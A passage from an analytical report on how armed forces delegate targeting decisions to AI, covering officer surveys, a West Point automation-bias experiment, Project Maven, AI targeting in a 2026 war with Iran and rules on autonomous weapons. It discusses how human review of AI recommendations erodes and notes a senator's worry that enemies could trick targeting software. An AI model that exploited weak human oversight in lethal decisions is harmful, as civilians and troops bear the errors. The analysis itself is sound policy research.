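There is less evidence from other countries. Lushenko cites work by Miron and colleagues (2025) on senior British officers at their staff college, whose attitudes depended on largely the same factors as the Americans' did. Neads and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Jai Galliott and Austin Wyatt, which found Australia's future military leaders somewhat divided over autonomous weapons. Researchers have also surveyed South Korean soldiers, but Lushenko notes that the Australian and Korean studies describe opinions without testing what causes them.

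These are all democracies allied to the United States. Officers in China or Russia may hold quite different views, and it would be hard to get honest survey answers from them. Neads and colleagues suspect that authoritarian governments are more likely to treat open disagreement among officers as a political matter.

Even in the United States, good samples of officers are hard to get. SCSP's *AI Potential Impact on the Army Officer Corps* (2026) drew on small surveys of infantry and artillery officers recruited through LinkedIn. These officers may be unusually interested in private-sector work or AI, and the study presents its results for these branches as a hypothesis for further research.

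### How cadets used a machine's advice

How people use AI advice is closer to delegation than what they say about it. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. They compared the cadets with 702 people who had done the same task in a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. All 702 were aged 25 or younger and had attended university.

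Participants learned to recognise the aircraft by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. After five practice rounds, they had ten test rounds, each with a partly hidden aircraft and a limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds, an adviser then gave its own identification, and participants could keep or change their first answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had undergone extensive testing or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right.

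The cadets switched answers at a rate of 6.5%, and the public at 11.6%. In Kahn and colleagues' descriptive tables, which include only rounds with advice, the rates are roughly twice as high, at 14% of 2,072 rounds for the cadets and 23% of 6,254 for the public. Kahn and colleagues do not explain the gap or say which rounds the lower rates cover. By either count, the cadets switched a little over half as often as the public.

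The cadets switched more often when the adviser was well tested (8.5%) than when it was not (4.6%), on the same unstated base as the lower pair of rates. They switched at almost the same rate whether the adviser was an AI (6.5%) or a person (6.1%). Neither distinction had a statistically significant effect on the public.

Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets adjust their trust to a system's quality. That would be sensible at work, where well-tested systems ought to be more accurate. But in the experiment, the researchers set the accuracy of the advice at random, so participants couldn't use the description of the testing to judge whether the advice was right. The cadets were relying on someone's word, and a manufacturer or commander who vouched for a poor system might have the same effect.

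### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias in the easier rounds with an AI adviser, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. The cadets changed their answer to follow wrong advice in 3.9% of 516 rounds, and the public did so in 9.0% of 1,592.

These percentages understate how often people followed wrong advice, because they appear to include rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed its advice an estimated 8.3% of the time, even though they could check the picture. The estimate for the public was 18.2%, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

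The reported rate of algorithm aversion is far higher, at 44.4% for the cadets and 45.1% for the public, but the cadets' figure is not a reliable estimate of how often they reject good advice. The measure counts everyone who did not switch after correct advice, which seems to include people whose first answer was already correct. If the AI gave good advice in 100 rounds and a cadet had already answered 77 of them correctly, all 77 would count as aversion even though the cadet agreed with the AI. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

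To measure how often people catch a machine's errors and how often they reject its good advice, a forecaster should look only at rounds in which the advice contradicted the person's first answer. When the advice matches the first answer and the person keeps it, the forecaster can't tell whether the person or the machine made the decision.

The experiment also leaves out a second kind of automation bias, failing to act because the machine raised no alarm. An officer who relies on software to flag ambulances may never look for one the software missed.

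### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in decision-making and AI helped the cadets, but say they cannot prove it. West Point also selects its students, and 72% of the cadets were men, compared with 43% of the public sample. The cadets also got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing between two answers. Someone who is guessing has little reason to stand by a first answer. The difference in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

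The three-year gap between the samples is another problem, because ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and by 2025 many people had seen a chatbot make confident mistakes. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying aircraft requires no knowledge of technology and that the average person's understanding of AI had probably changed little. The first point is convincing for the identification task but less so for how people treat an adviser described as an AI. Repeating the public survey with Americans of the same age would remove much of the doubt.

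Despite these problems, the result still has value as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military group, and it counts against the common assumption that soldiers will always follow a machine's advice. But the participants were students, and fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part. Officers with fifteen years' service who have used a targeting system every night for months could behave differently.

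### Approval, trust, use and delegation

The cadets and the public scored almost the same on a seven-question index of trust in AI (0.61 and 0.59 out of 1), but the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. In the combined sample, a person's score did not predict whether they would follow wrong advice. The index was therefore a poor substitute for observing how people used AI.

An officer may approve of the army having AI without trusting a particular system. Approval and trust can also change without any change in how officers use AI or what they delegate to it.

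In the 2017 Australian exercise, the system had senior approval and appeared to be in use, but the staff did not rely on it. Drones, too, have been used without much trust. In 2017, when the United States had been using armed drones for about sixteen years, Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald reported that the American troops who direct air strikes from the ground preferred crewed aircraft when soldiers were under fire. Drone operators disputed the finding.

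Officers who distrust a system may also delegate to it when they have no time to check its advice. For example, two brigades might have the same targeting program. Officers in the first like it and consult it for 40% of their decisions, but they accept its advice without checking only one time in ten, so they delegate 4% of their decisions to it. Officers in the second dislike it, but their commander orders them to consult it for every decision. They have time to check only half of its advice and accept the rest, so they delegate 50%. Anyone judging by a survey of attitudes would wrongly expect the first brigade to delegate more.

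Orders matter because officers choose their tools less freely than consumers do. Lushenko accepts that senior officers may have no choice about whether to adopt AI, though their rank gives them some influence over how they adopt it. Kahn and colleagues warn that standard procedures could require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. The institution would then have delegated the decision, and tests of individual officers for automation bias would not detect that delegation.

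### Why peacetime attitudes may not last

Lushenko points out that his officers rated imaginary systems without the fear and lack of sleep of a real crisis. The West Point cadets had only seconds to decide, but their mistakes had no consequences. In war, a wrong recommendation can kill civilians or friendly troops, the risk that lowered officers' trust most. A slow decision can let an enemy launcher escape or fire again, a risk the surveys barely covered.

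These pressures could push officers either way. An army that is losing soldiers to enemy drones may accept a system it would have rejected a year earlier, while one widely reported strike on a school could turn the same officers against it. Army and Marine attitudes moved in opposite directions between 2000 and 2002, so a forecaster can't assume that a war will affect every service alike. Personal experience of combat made little or no difference to officers' answers in either of those surveys. The outcome of a recent campaign that the whole service had watched seems to have mattered more.

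The way commanders use AI can also change before officers' attitudes do. In the 2026 war with Iran, American commanders reportedly relied heavily on AI to speed up targeting, although senior officers had shown no eagerness to do so in the 2023 surveys.

Officers' attitudes are probably a better guide to the order in which they will accept different uses of AI than to when they will accept them. The American results suggest that officers will accept AI for intelligence before AI for strikes, and shared control before full autonomy. The most useful evidence for predicting delegation in war would come from long, tiring exercises with experienced officers, known errors planted among the AI's recommendations, and a real penalty for answering late.

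## AI in military targeting: use and rules up to 2026

The surveyed officers were more willing to accept AI for intelligence than for strikes, although since 1980 their services had owned weapons that could fire without an order for each shot. The tasks that armed forces have given to machines, and when they wrote rules for them, are a better guide to delegation than what officers expect to accept.

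### Air defence, where machines already fire

The US Navy's Phalanx gun entered service in 1980. Its radar finds incoming missiles, and in automatic mode the gun fires at them by itself. In 1983 the cruiser *Ticonderoga* introduced Aegis, a combat system that connects a ship's radar to its missiles. The captain decides how much Aegis does on its own. Usually it tracks and ranks threats, and a person fires. In its most automatic mode, it launches at anything that meets conditions the captain has set, unless someone stops it. The Army's Patriot missile batteries, also from the 1980s, offer a similar choice. All three systems can work at the third level of delegation, although crews often keep them at the second.

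Automatic fire was acceptable on ships partly because a sea-skimming missile may give little more than a minute's warning, and partly because the captain stays in command. The target is also a machine, and its speed and heading distinguish it fairly well from anything else in the sky. Few of these reasons apply to an army hunting for rocket launchers, which can be parked beside a school.

Two disasters in the Persian Gulf show that keeping a person in charge was not always safer. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors while the ship's Phalanx was on standby. Less than fourteen months later the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 while fighting Iranian gunboats, killing all 290 people aboard the airliner.

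A person decided to fire on the airliner. The Navy's investigation found that Aegis had recorded the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian code, while crew members reported that it was descending and sending a military one. Aegis displayed correct readings but did not identify the aircraft as civilian, so the case is a weaker example of people rejecting a machine's advice than Kahn and colleagues suggest.

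Patriot crews made the opposite mistake during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March a Patriot system classified a returning British Tornado as an anti-radar missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, accepted the classification and fired, killing both British airmen. The next day an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to him. On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

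The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot missile system had operated largely automatically and that its crews had learned to trust the software. This suited the mass Soviet attack that Patriot's designers had planned for, but in Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. If each sortie had passed one battery and the software had misidentified only one friendly aircraft in 10,000 as a missile, it would have flagged about four friendly aircraft alongside the nine missiles. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, so a military can decide to take back some of the judgment it has delegated.

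### Project Maven before the war with Iran

Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work created Project Maven in April 2017 because analysts could not watch all the video drones were sending back. By the end of the year, its software was marking objects in footage for American units overseas, though at that stage it only provided information. Google supplied some of the early technology but decided in 2018 not to renew its contract, after thousands of its employees protested. Other companies continued the work. Palantir later built the Maven Smart System, which puts intelligence from many sources on one map and helps staff turn a detection into a target.

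The 18th Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters in North Carolina, did much to make Maven a targeting tool. From 2020 it ran exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which staff used the software to find targets and pass them to aircraft and artillery. Engineers then changed the software in response to complaints. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, reported in 2024 that about 20 people at the corps could match a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

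The comparison is loose because the 20 people were working in exercises, whereas the earlier cell was fighting a war. Better communications since 2003 would also have reduced the staff needed, even without AI. Maven also appeared to be less accurate than the corps' analysts, who identified tanks correctly 84% of the time, according to figures published in early 2024. Maven managed about 60%, and less than 30% in snow.

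American forces were nevertheless using Maven in combat by then. Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, said Maven's algorithms had helped to narrow down targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria on 2 February 2024. Officers still planned how to hit the targets. The command's chief technology officer said that in exercises AI had often done worse than people at proposing the best weapon or the order of attack.

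In a March 2026 memo, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made Maven a programme of record, which gives it a stable place in the budget. Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every combatant command, the headquarters responsible for each region, was already using the system. Dating adoption from Feinberg's memo would therefore place it at least two years too late.

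### Targeting in the war with Iran

The United States began striking Iran on 28 February 2026 in Operation Epic Fury. US forces hit more than 2,000 targets within days, 1,000 of them in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Central Command confirmed that it was using a range of AI tools to manage data. Schogol, a reporter for the military news site Task & Purpose, describes a sworn statement in which the Pentagon's AI chief credited AI with helping to send 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets in 96 hours.

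A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but officers may have had longer than that to check each one. Ten officers reviewing different targets at the same time would each have had more than 14 minutes per target. Planners had also probably chosen many of the first day's targets, such as air bases, before the war. AI was part of a very fast operation, but we can't tell from the pace how many decisions officers had handed over to it.

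Formally, people made the targeting decisions. CNN quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth telling senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions". But the tools were designed for speed. The New Yorker reported that a person needed four clicks to get from identifying a target to destroying it, according to Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026). The number of clicks doesn't show how carefully the person studied the target first. Only tests with planted errors would show that, and the Pentagon has not published any from this war.

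AI also moved further into planning. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes software agents, programs that carry out several steps by themselves, for commanders choosing what to strike. As long as a commander picks from the options, such a tool only makes recommendations. But it takes over the search for options, so the commander may never learn of one it leaves out.

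In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, an analyst named Clark explains why this step differs from marking tanks in video. In conventional planning, many people with different expertise check one another as they work. Software may consider the same factors, but it is almost impossible to see how it reached its answer. If he is right, some of the staff the 18th Airborne Corps no longer needed had also been a safeguard. Defenders of the tool can reply that large staffs make mistakes too, as the full combat team aboard *Vincennes* did.

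### The strike on a school in Minab

Early in the war, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. Small Wars Journal puts the death toll at 175, most of them young girls. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* calls the strike a mistake that reportedly came from outdated data labelling the school as a military site.

Nobody has publicly established that AI proposed the school as a target. Commentators speculated about the role of Claude, a general-purpose AI model from the American company Anthropic, because the military used it on the first day of the war. According to Small Wars Journal, the technology scholar Kevin Baker thought that Maven and the officials behind it bore much more responsibility than Claude. The school had stopped being part of a Revolutionary Guard compound by 2016. Baker said that people failed to update a database and others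 built a system "fast enough to make that failure lethal".

His explanation is plausible, but outdated maps have led people to bomb the wrong building without any AI. In 1999 American aircraft struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after officials relied on old information about its location. If Baker is right about the database, the Minab case also shows a weakness in human review. An officer who checks a recommendation against the same record it was based on will agree with it, however much time the officer has. To catch the error, the officer needs separate evidence, such as recent imagery of children in a playground.

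At a hearing on 16 September 2026, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, Oliverio reported. This was probably the hearing announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The commission is a House body that can investigate but cannot pass bills. The testimony made careless review politically riskier, but it did not establish what AI had done in Minab.

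### Israel, Britain, China and the war in Ukraine

Israel probably used AI to recommend targets on a large scale before the United States did. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of its armed forces, said in 2023 that a system had produced 100 targets a day in Gaza during the 2021 fighting, where analysts had once produced 50 a year. The Israeli military says one such system, the Gospel, recommends targets to an analyst, who makes a separate identification.

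Lavender, which concerns people instead of buildings, is more disputed. In April 2024 the magazine +972 quoted unnamed intelligence officers who said that it had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and was wrong about a tenth of the time. The military replied that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people to attack. On either account, Lavender's formal role is to make recommendations. The dispute is over how closely people checked them, which outsiders cannot measure without the military's records.

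British defence ministry policy JSP 936 calls for "appropriate human oversight", which The Cove compares with the American and Australian standards. In 2025 the government announced plans to spend £1 billion on a "digital targeting web" connecting sensors and weapons by 2027, and the army tested a smaller version in Estonia. These projects are meant to shorten the time between finding and hitting a target, so British officers will face the same pressure as Americans to review targets quickly.

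China publishes far more about which autonomous weapons it would ban than about how its military uses AI. In United Nations talks, it has supported banning autonomous weapons that have several features, including that nobody can terminate them and that they learn beyond human expectations. A drone its operators could recall would fall outside that definition. Schogol quotes Ross Coffman, a retired American general, as saying that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace humans with AI. This is his opinion about their intentions, and it gives little information about how Chinese officers make decisions now.

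Russia has a stronger claim to having reached the fourth level. According to Just Security, Russia deployed the V2U attack drone in February 2025, and Ukrainian intelligence described the drone as able to find, choose and attack targets without a radio link. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, inconsistently calls the V2U fully autonomous while concluding that nobody has fielded a drone that can do everything by itself. The autonomy of the Turkish Kargu-2 is also disputed. A 2021 United Nations report linked it to attacks in Libya without a data connection, but its manufacturer denies that it was autonomous.

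Ukraine's most important military software, Delta, supports whole operations rather than single drones. Volunteers began it in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in the Donbas, and it later added live video with AI analysis, tools to tell friendly drones from hostile ones, and secure messaging. A typical strike by one small drone still takes three to six people, according to CSIS, including a commander who decides whether to attack. Ukraine has far more drones than trained crews, which gives it a strong reason to automate some of that work.

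The table shows the highest level that reports describe for each system. A crew may use the same system at a lower level.

| System | Date | Highest reported level |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot | 1980s | AI or other automation acts unless a person stops it |
| Harpy | Early 1990s | Acts with no person able to step in, against radars only |
| Maven video analysis | 2017 | AI informs |
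| Kargu-2 in Libya | 2020 | Disputed |
| Israel's Gospel | By 2021 | AI recommends and a person decides |
| Maven in air strikes | By 2024 | AI recommends and a person decides |
| V2U | 2025 | Reportedly acts with no person able to step in |
| American agentic targeting tool | 2026 | AI recommends and a person decides |

The level of authority given to machines has not risen steadily over time. Air defence systems of the 1980s had more authority to fire than the far more capable software of 2026, because their tasks were narrow and left people no time to think. The next moves to the third level will probably come where both conditions hold, such as in shooting down drones, before they come in ground attack.

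### Directive 3000.09 and the software it leaves out

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012, more than thirty years after American ships began carrying automatic guns. The directive applied lighter rules to supervised weapons that defend ships and bases, largely accepting what the services were already doing. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, interprets the January 2023 revision as an attempt to help bring more autonomous weapons into service.

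Michael Horowitz, who developed adoption capacity theory, was then the Pentagon official in charge of the revision. In Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* (2023), he described a more modest aim of making sure that people inside and outside the Pentagon understood the directive the same way. The update also took account of advances in AI and created a senior oversight group. The two readings are compatible, since a service is more likely to propose an autonomous weapon if it knows how to get one approved.

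The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* centres on "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard with no fixed definition. In 2016 American diplomats told the United Nations that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the weapon and its surroundings. The directive is more specific about changes to weapons. Making a non-autonomous weapon autonomous can require senior approval, as can substantially changing an approved weapon's algorithms or targets. A software update that moves a drone up a level of autonomy should therefore trigger a review, but a change in how closely operators check the drone would not.

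Officials have described the standard in contradictory ways. A Pentagon official told NOTUS in June 2026 that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". But at an event in February 2024, Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said of keeping a human in the loop for every autonomous decision, "I don't think that's possible ..." (The Washington Times, 2024). An Air Force colonel at the same event described a shift from people driving decisions to people supervising actions.

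DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026) distinguishes a human "in the loop", who takes a direct part in the process, from one "on the loop", who oversees it. These roughly match the second and third levels here. By that usage, Martell was right about the directive, which requires judgment but does not require a person to approve each attack. White House guidance from October 2024 did use the phrase "in the loop" for nuclear weapons, and prohibited removing the human from actions critical to the president's decision. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 rescinded that guidance.

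The directive's larger gap is in how it is applied to software. CSIS argues that a program that selects targets and assigns weapons to them meets the directive's functional definition of an autonomous weapon, yet officials apply the definition to drones and missiles. It proposes covering any software agent that can select and engage targets without further human action. This would close the gap for future systems at the upper two levels. It would still not cover Maven, because a person approves Maven's targets, or any system whose targets a person approves without really checking them.

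### New orders and new doctrine in 2026

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. CNN reports that the law mainly makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions and sets no explicit limit on where AI may be used in the process. The limits on military use of AI therefore depend heavily on the Pentagon's own policies, which the secretary can change.

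The Pentagon's targeting doctrine changed next. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, summarised internal documents seen by Bloomberg and dated the new version's approval to April 2026. Bloomberg reported on 25 June that the doctrine envisages AI that initiates actions while people monitor it. That would be the third level, well beyond tools that suggest options. Doctrine permits and guides such use, but it does not prove that any headquarters was working that way. A weapon that selected its own targets would still need approval under Directive 3000.09.

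President Donald Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) on 5 June. It required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The memorandum presses agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to AI, but it also requires systems that people can monitor and correct, and it keeps commanders accountable. It does not authorize fully autonomous weapons. The 90 days ended on 3 September, so anyone scoring a forecast about the directive should first check which version is in force.

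Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the haste and asked how the Pentagon would prevent autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and targeting recommendations from causing friendly fire (Gallego, 2026), as Patriot missiles did in 2003, with deaths. He added that the United States could lose the use of allied bases after an accident abroad, which would give an enemy a reason to trick the software into causing one. Horowitz was less worried and told NOTUS that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, though he had overseen the existing text and so had some reason to think it adaptable.

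### Congress tries to write the rules into law

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee added controls on autonomous weapons and military AI to its annual defence bill, which it approved 18 to 9. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes requirements that go further than the directive's general standard. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses.

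The records could matter most for forecasting, because investigators could use them to compare what a program recommended with what officers did next, and so measure how often people caught its errors. The bill also covers AI used to plan attacks, which widens the rules beyond weapons. It would bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but not from helping to choose nuclear targets.

The bill's supporters wanted a law because a directive is easy to change. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Georgia quoted by Small Wars Journal, warned that officials can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise a directive. He also feared that the bill might keep only the appearance of human control. Enforcement would depend on the Pentagon's independent testing office, and the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

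The bill urges the Pentagon to use more autonomous systems and calls for a command to develop them. Another provision, from a Democrat and a Republican, would make the Pentagon study whether AI is eroding essential military skills. Losing these skills would make delegation harder to reverse, because a staff that no longer knows how to find targets by hand cannot easily go back to it.

The House committee's version gives the Pentagon more freedom, because it only orders an update to the directive and lists issues to consider. In late June the Senate bill had not reached the floor, and Liang thought it uncertain whether the full Congress would pass it. Committee approval is therefore weak evidence that the stricter requirements will become law.

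### Anthropic's limits on Claude

Anthropic refused to drop its Pentagon contract's restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon responded in February and March 2026 with what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions against the company. The military had used Anthropic's model, Claude, in the capture of Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January, and it used Claude again on the first day of the Iran war, during the dispute.

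Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon argued that officers, who answer to an elected government, should decide how to use the models, and that a company should not be able to switch off a program the military relies on or veto a lawful operation. Both concerns are reasonable. Jovana Davidovic, who studies military ethics at the University of Iowa, notes that developers' choices determine more of the outcome as a system becomes more autonomous, which supports giving developers some responsibility for limits. But they could meet that responsibility through warnings and tests instead of a contractual ban.

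The June memorandum supported the Pentagon's position. Under it, no company may be able to disable or restrict an AI system that troops depend on, and agencies must buy from several suppliers. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) advised clients that the government would end contracts with AI companies that wish to limit its use of their products. The text on ending contracts is somewhat narrower. It applies to companies with a repeated pattern of conduct against the policy, and agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year.

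The restrictions affected only the fourth level, so they did not stop the military from using Claude to analyse intelligence and suggest targets. Google's departure from Maven in 2018 also had little lasting effect, because other companies wanted the work. A single supplier can significantly delay delegation only if its model is clearly better than the alternatives or if other suppliers set the same limit. The Pentagon objected to a supplier's veto in principle, so its reaction is not good evidence that it was about to field autonomous weapons.

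### Whether rules led or followed

The answer depends on the level of delegation. This table compares American practice with the first known military-wide rule covering it.

| Judgment | First known use | Written rule | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing at incoming missiles unless stopped | 1980 | Directive of 2012 | Practice led by 32 years |
| Recommending targets for air strikes | By February 2024 | Doctrine of April 2026 | Practice led by about two years |
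| Attacking with no person able to step in | No confirmed offensive use | Directive of 2012 | The rule came first |

The first gap is partly an artefact, because ships had their own instructions for Phalanx and Aegis long before 2012. The second is uncertain because earlier doctrine already allowed staff to use software, though it didn't mention AI. Even so, both cases suggest that new rules at the lower three levels tend to confirm what units already do. At the fourth level, the Pentagon has had a procedure for approving weapons since 2012, but no such offensive weapon is known to have entered American service. A new directive that shortened the procedure would remove one obstacle, but it might have no more effect than the old one until a branch of the military wanted the weapon.

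### Commanders, ministers, war and suppliers

Maven began with an order from Work, a senior civilian, as Posen's theory of civilian pressure would predict, but that order produced software for labelling video. The staff of a corps headquarters, who had a practical problem and engineers willing to change the program for them, extended it to targeting. That was partly a change from below, although a lieutenant general's staff are far senior to the gun crews and truck drivers in the studies of battlefield improvisation.

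Michael Kurilla's career may explain how the method spread. He led the 18th Airborne Corps when the Scarlet Dragon exercises began, then commanded American forces in the Middle East from 2022 to 2025. Those forces used Maven to help choose targets for the strikes of February 2024. Senior champions play this role in Rosen's theory. The theory also predicts that younger specialists will have a promotion path before the method becomes doctrine, but here the doctrine came first. The first workable software dates from 2017 and the new doctrine from 2026, while a career path in autonomous warfare is still a proposal. Targeting officers who use Maven keep the same posts, so the services did not need to create a new career path.

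War seems to have increased the scale of use more than the level. Seck (2026) reported in *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* that Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads the Air Force's special operations, said necessity had been "the mother of invention" in applying machine learning tools against Iran. The tools he described were already available. The April doctrine appeared only weeks after the war began. Militaries usually take much longer to revise doctrine, so work on it had probably started before the first strike.

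Senior officials pushed hardest for military AI after the software had proved useful. Feinberg gave Maven a permanent budget, Hegseth changed the terms for suppliers, and Trump ordered the directive rewritten. The group that buys autonomous systems for all the services started with $225 million in late 2025, and the Pentagon requested about $54 billion for it in the next budget, 240 times as much. Hegseth then announced the Autonomous Warfare Command at a Marine base on 30 September (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

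The best explanation for the second level is that an operational headquarters developed the method, a commander took it to a theatre at war, and civilians then paid for it and gave it formal status. CSIS criticises American programmes for starting with grand concepts in Washington and pushing them towards users, and Maven succeeded partly because it avoided that approach. Delta avoided it even more fully, since soldiers' needs shaped it from the beginning.

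Ground attack may not reach the third level this way, because a unit cannot move a weapon to that level without senior approval and someone willing to take responsibility for the result. Civilian pressure should therefore matter more. If a new directive makes approval easier, several services applying at once would suggest that the old rule was the main obstacle, while no applications within two or three years would show that it was not.

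## Doctors, judges, pilots and weather forecasters

American officers began using AI to recommend targets before any military-wide rule covered it, but they kept the final decision. Other professions have much longer experience with machines that can do part of their work. Doctors have known about accurate formulas since the 1950s, and airlines began flying jets with smaller crews in the 1960s. If these professions also accepted advice quickly and gave up decisions slowly, forecasters can draw on evidence from more than a few armed forces.

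### Formulas and doctors since 1954

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared how well experts and simple formulas predicted outcomes such as whether a patient would respond to treatment or a prisoner would break parole. In nearly every study, the formula did at least as well as the expert. By 2000 William Grove and colleagues had collected 136 comparisons from medicine and psychology. The formula was clearly better in almost half and the expert in eight, with little difference in the rest.

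Meehl also gave the best argument for letting experts overrule a formula. If a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg, the observer should ignore the formula. But experts think they see such exceptions too often. Suppose a formula is right in 80 cases out of 100 and a doctor overrules it in 20 typical cases. The formula would have been right in 16 of those, so the doctor has to be right in more than 16 to improve on it. A doctor who is right in only ten lowers the total to 74.

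These results changed practice very little. In the early 1970s Tim de Dombal and colleagues in Leeds tested a program that diagnosed severe stomach pain. It was right for about 92% of 304 patients, compared with about 80% for the most senior doctor on each case, yet few hospitals adopted it. Staff had to record symptoms in a standard way, and the program did less well in some places where patients and records differed from those in Leeds. Doctors more readily accepted scores that they could work out themselves and were free to ignore.

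Accuracy alone has therefore not been enough to move medical decisions to machines in half a century. But most of the early formulas answered one narrow question and offered modest improvements, so doctors had little reason to reorganise their work around them. AI that reads most kinds of scan is a stronger test of whether doctors are willing to delegate.

### Radiologists after Hinton's forecast

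In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would obviously read scans better within five years. Inside Story quotes him as adding that it might take ten. Ten years later, the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10%, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, and employers were advertising 7,469 jobs in May 2026.

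New doctors have not avoided radiology either. Gans reports in *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016* that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 radiology training places in 2025. The government expects radiology employment to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*.

Hinton's technical forecast was much better than his advice about training. Knowable Magazine's *AI won’t replace radiologists but will change their jobs* concludes that AI now matches or exceeds radiologists' performance. Gans, who heard Hinton's remark in person, thinks AI does well only on the minority of questions that have enough clean data. Reading scans is also only part of the job. Radiologists advise other doctors, and some carry out procedures. Hinton has since said that he was talking only about image analysis.

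Demand also grew. Radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI tools made scans cheaper and faster, and partly because Americans were getting older and more of them had health insurance. AI may therefore have saved labour even though the number of jobs grew, since hospitals might have hired even more radiologists without it.

Payment rules also protect the radiologist's role. Medicare and Medicaid, the main American public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. A hospital that let AI read scans alone would lose that income, and it is unclear who would be responsible for a missed tumour.

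These rules still require a doctor's signature, but they don't guarantee a careful reading. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist, used to read 150 to 200 studies in a night shift. Reading 200 in ten hours leaves three minutes for each. His company now sells software that saves radiologists nearly an hour per shift by drafting the conclusions of their reports. If tired doctors stop checking the drafts, they will have handed part of the diagnosis to the software without any change in employment or payment figures.

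### Medical AI that works without a doctor

A few systems are already allowed to act alone. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes, without requiring a specialist to interpret the result. In a trial of about 900 patients, it found 87% of those with significant disease and correctly cleared 91% of the others. The manufacturer accepted liability for the program's errors.

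Adoption was slow even with permission. Kevin Wu and colleagues found only about 15,000 American insurance claims for AI eye examinations of this kind by mid-2023, although more than 35 million Americans have diabetes. In 2022 European regulators approved ChestLink, a system from the Lithuanian company Oxipit that can report a chest X-ray by itself if it finds nothing abnormal, and leaves all others to radiologists.

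In January 2026 Utah started a trial in which AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor approving each one. Doctors reviewed the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and the trial excluded painkillers with a risk of abuse. Doctronic bought malpractice insurance for its system.

These systems do narrow, repetitive work that many doctors are glad to lose. In Utah and in the case of IDx-DR, a company also took on some of the legal risk. The systems reach the highest level of delegation for a single result or prescription, although a patient can still see a doctor afterwards. The first tasks that militaries delegate this fully may also be routine ones that no branch wants to keep.

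### Kentucky judges and risk scores

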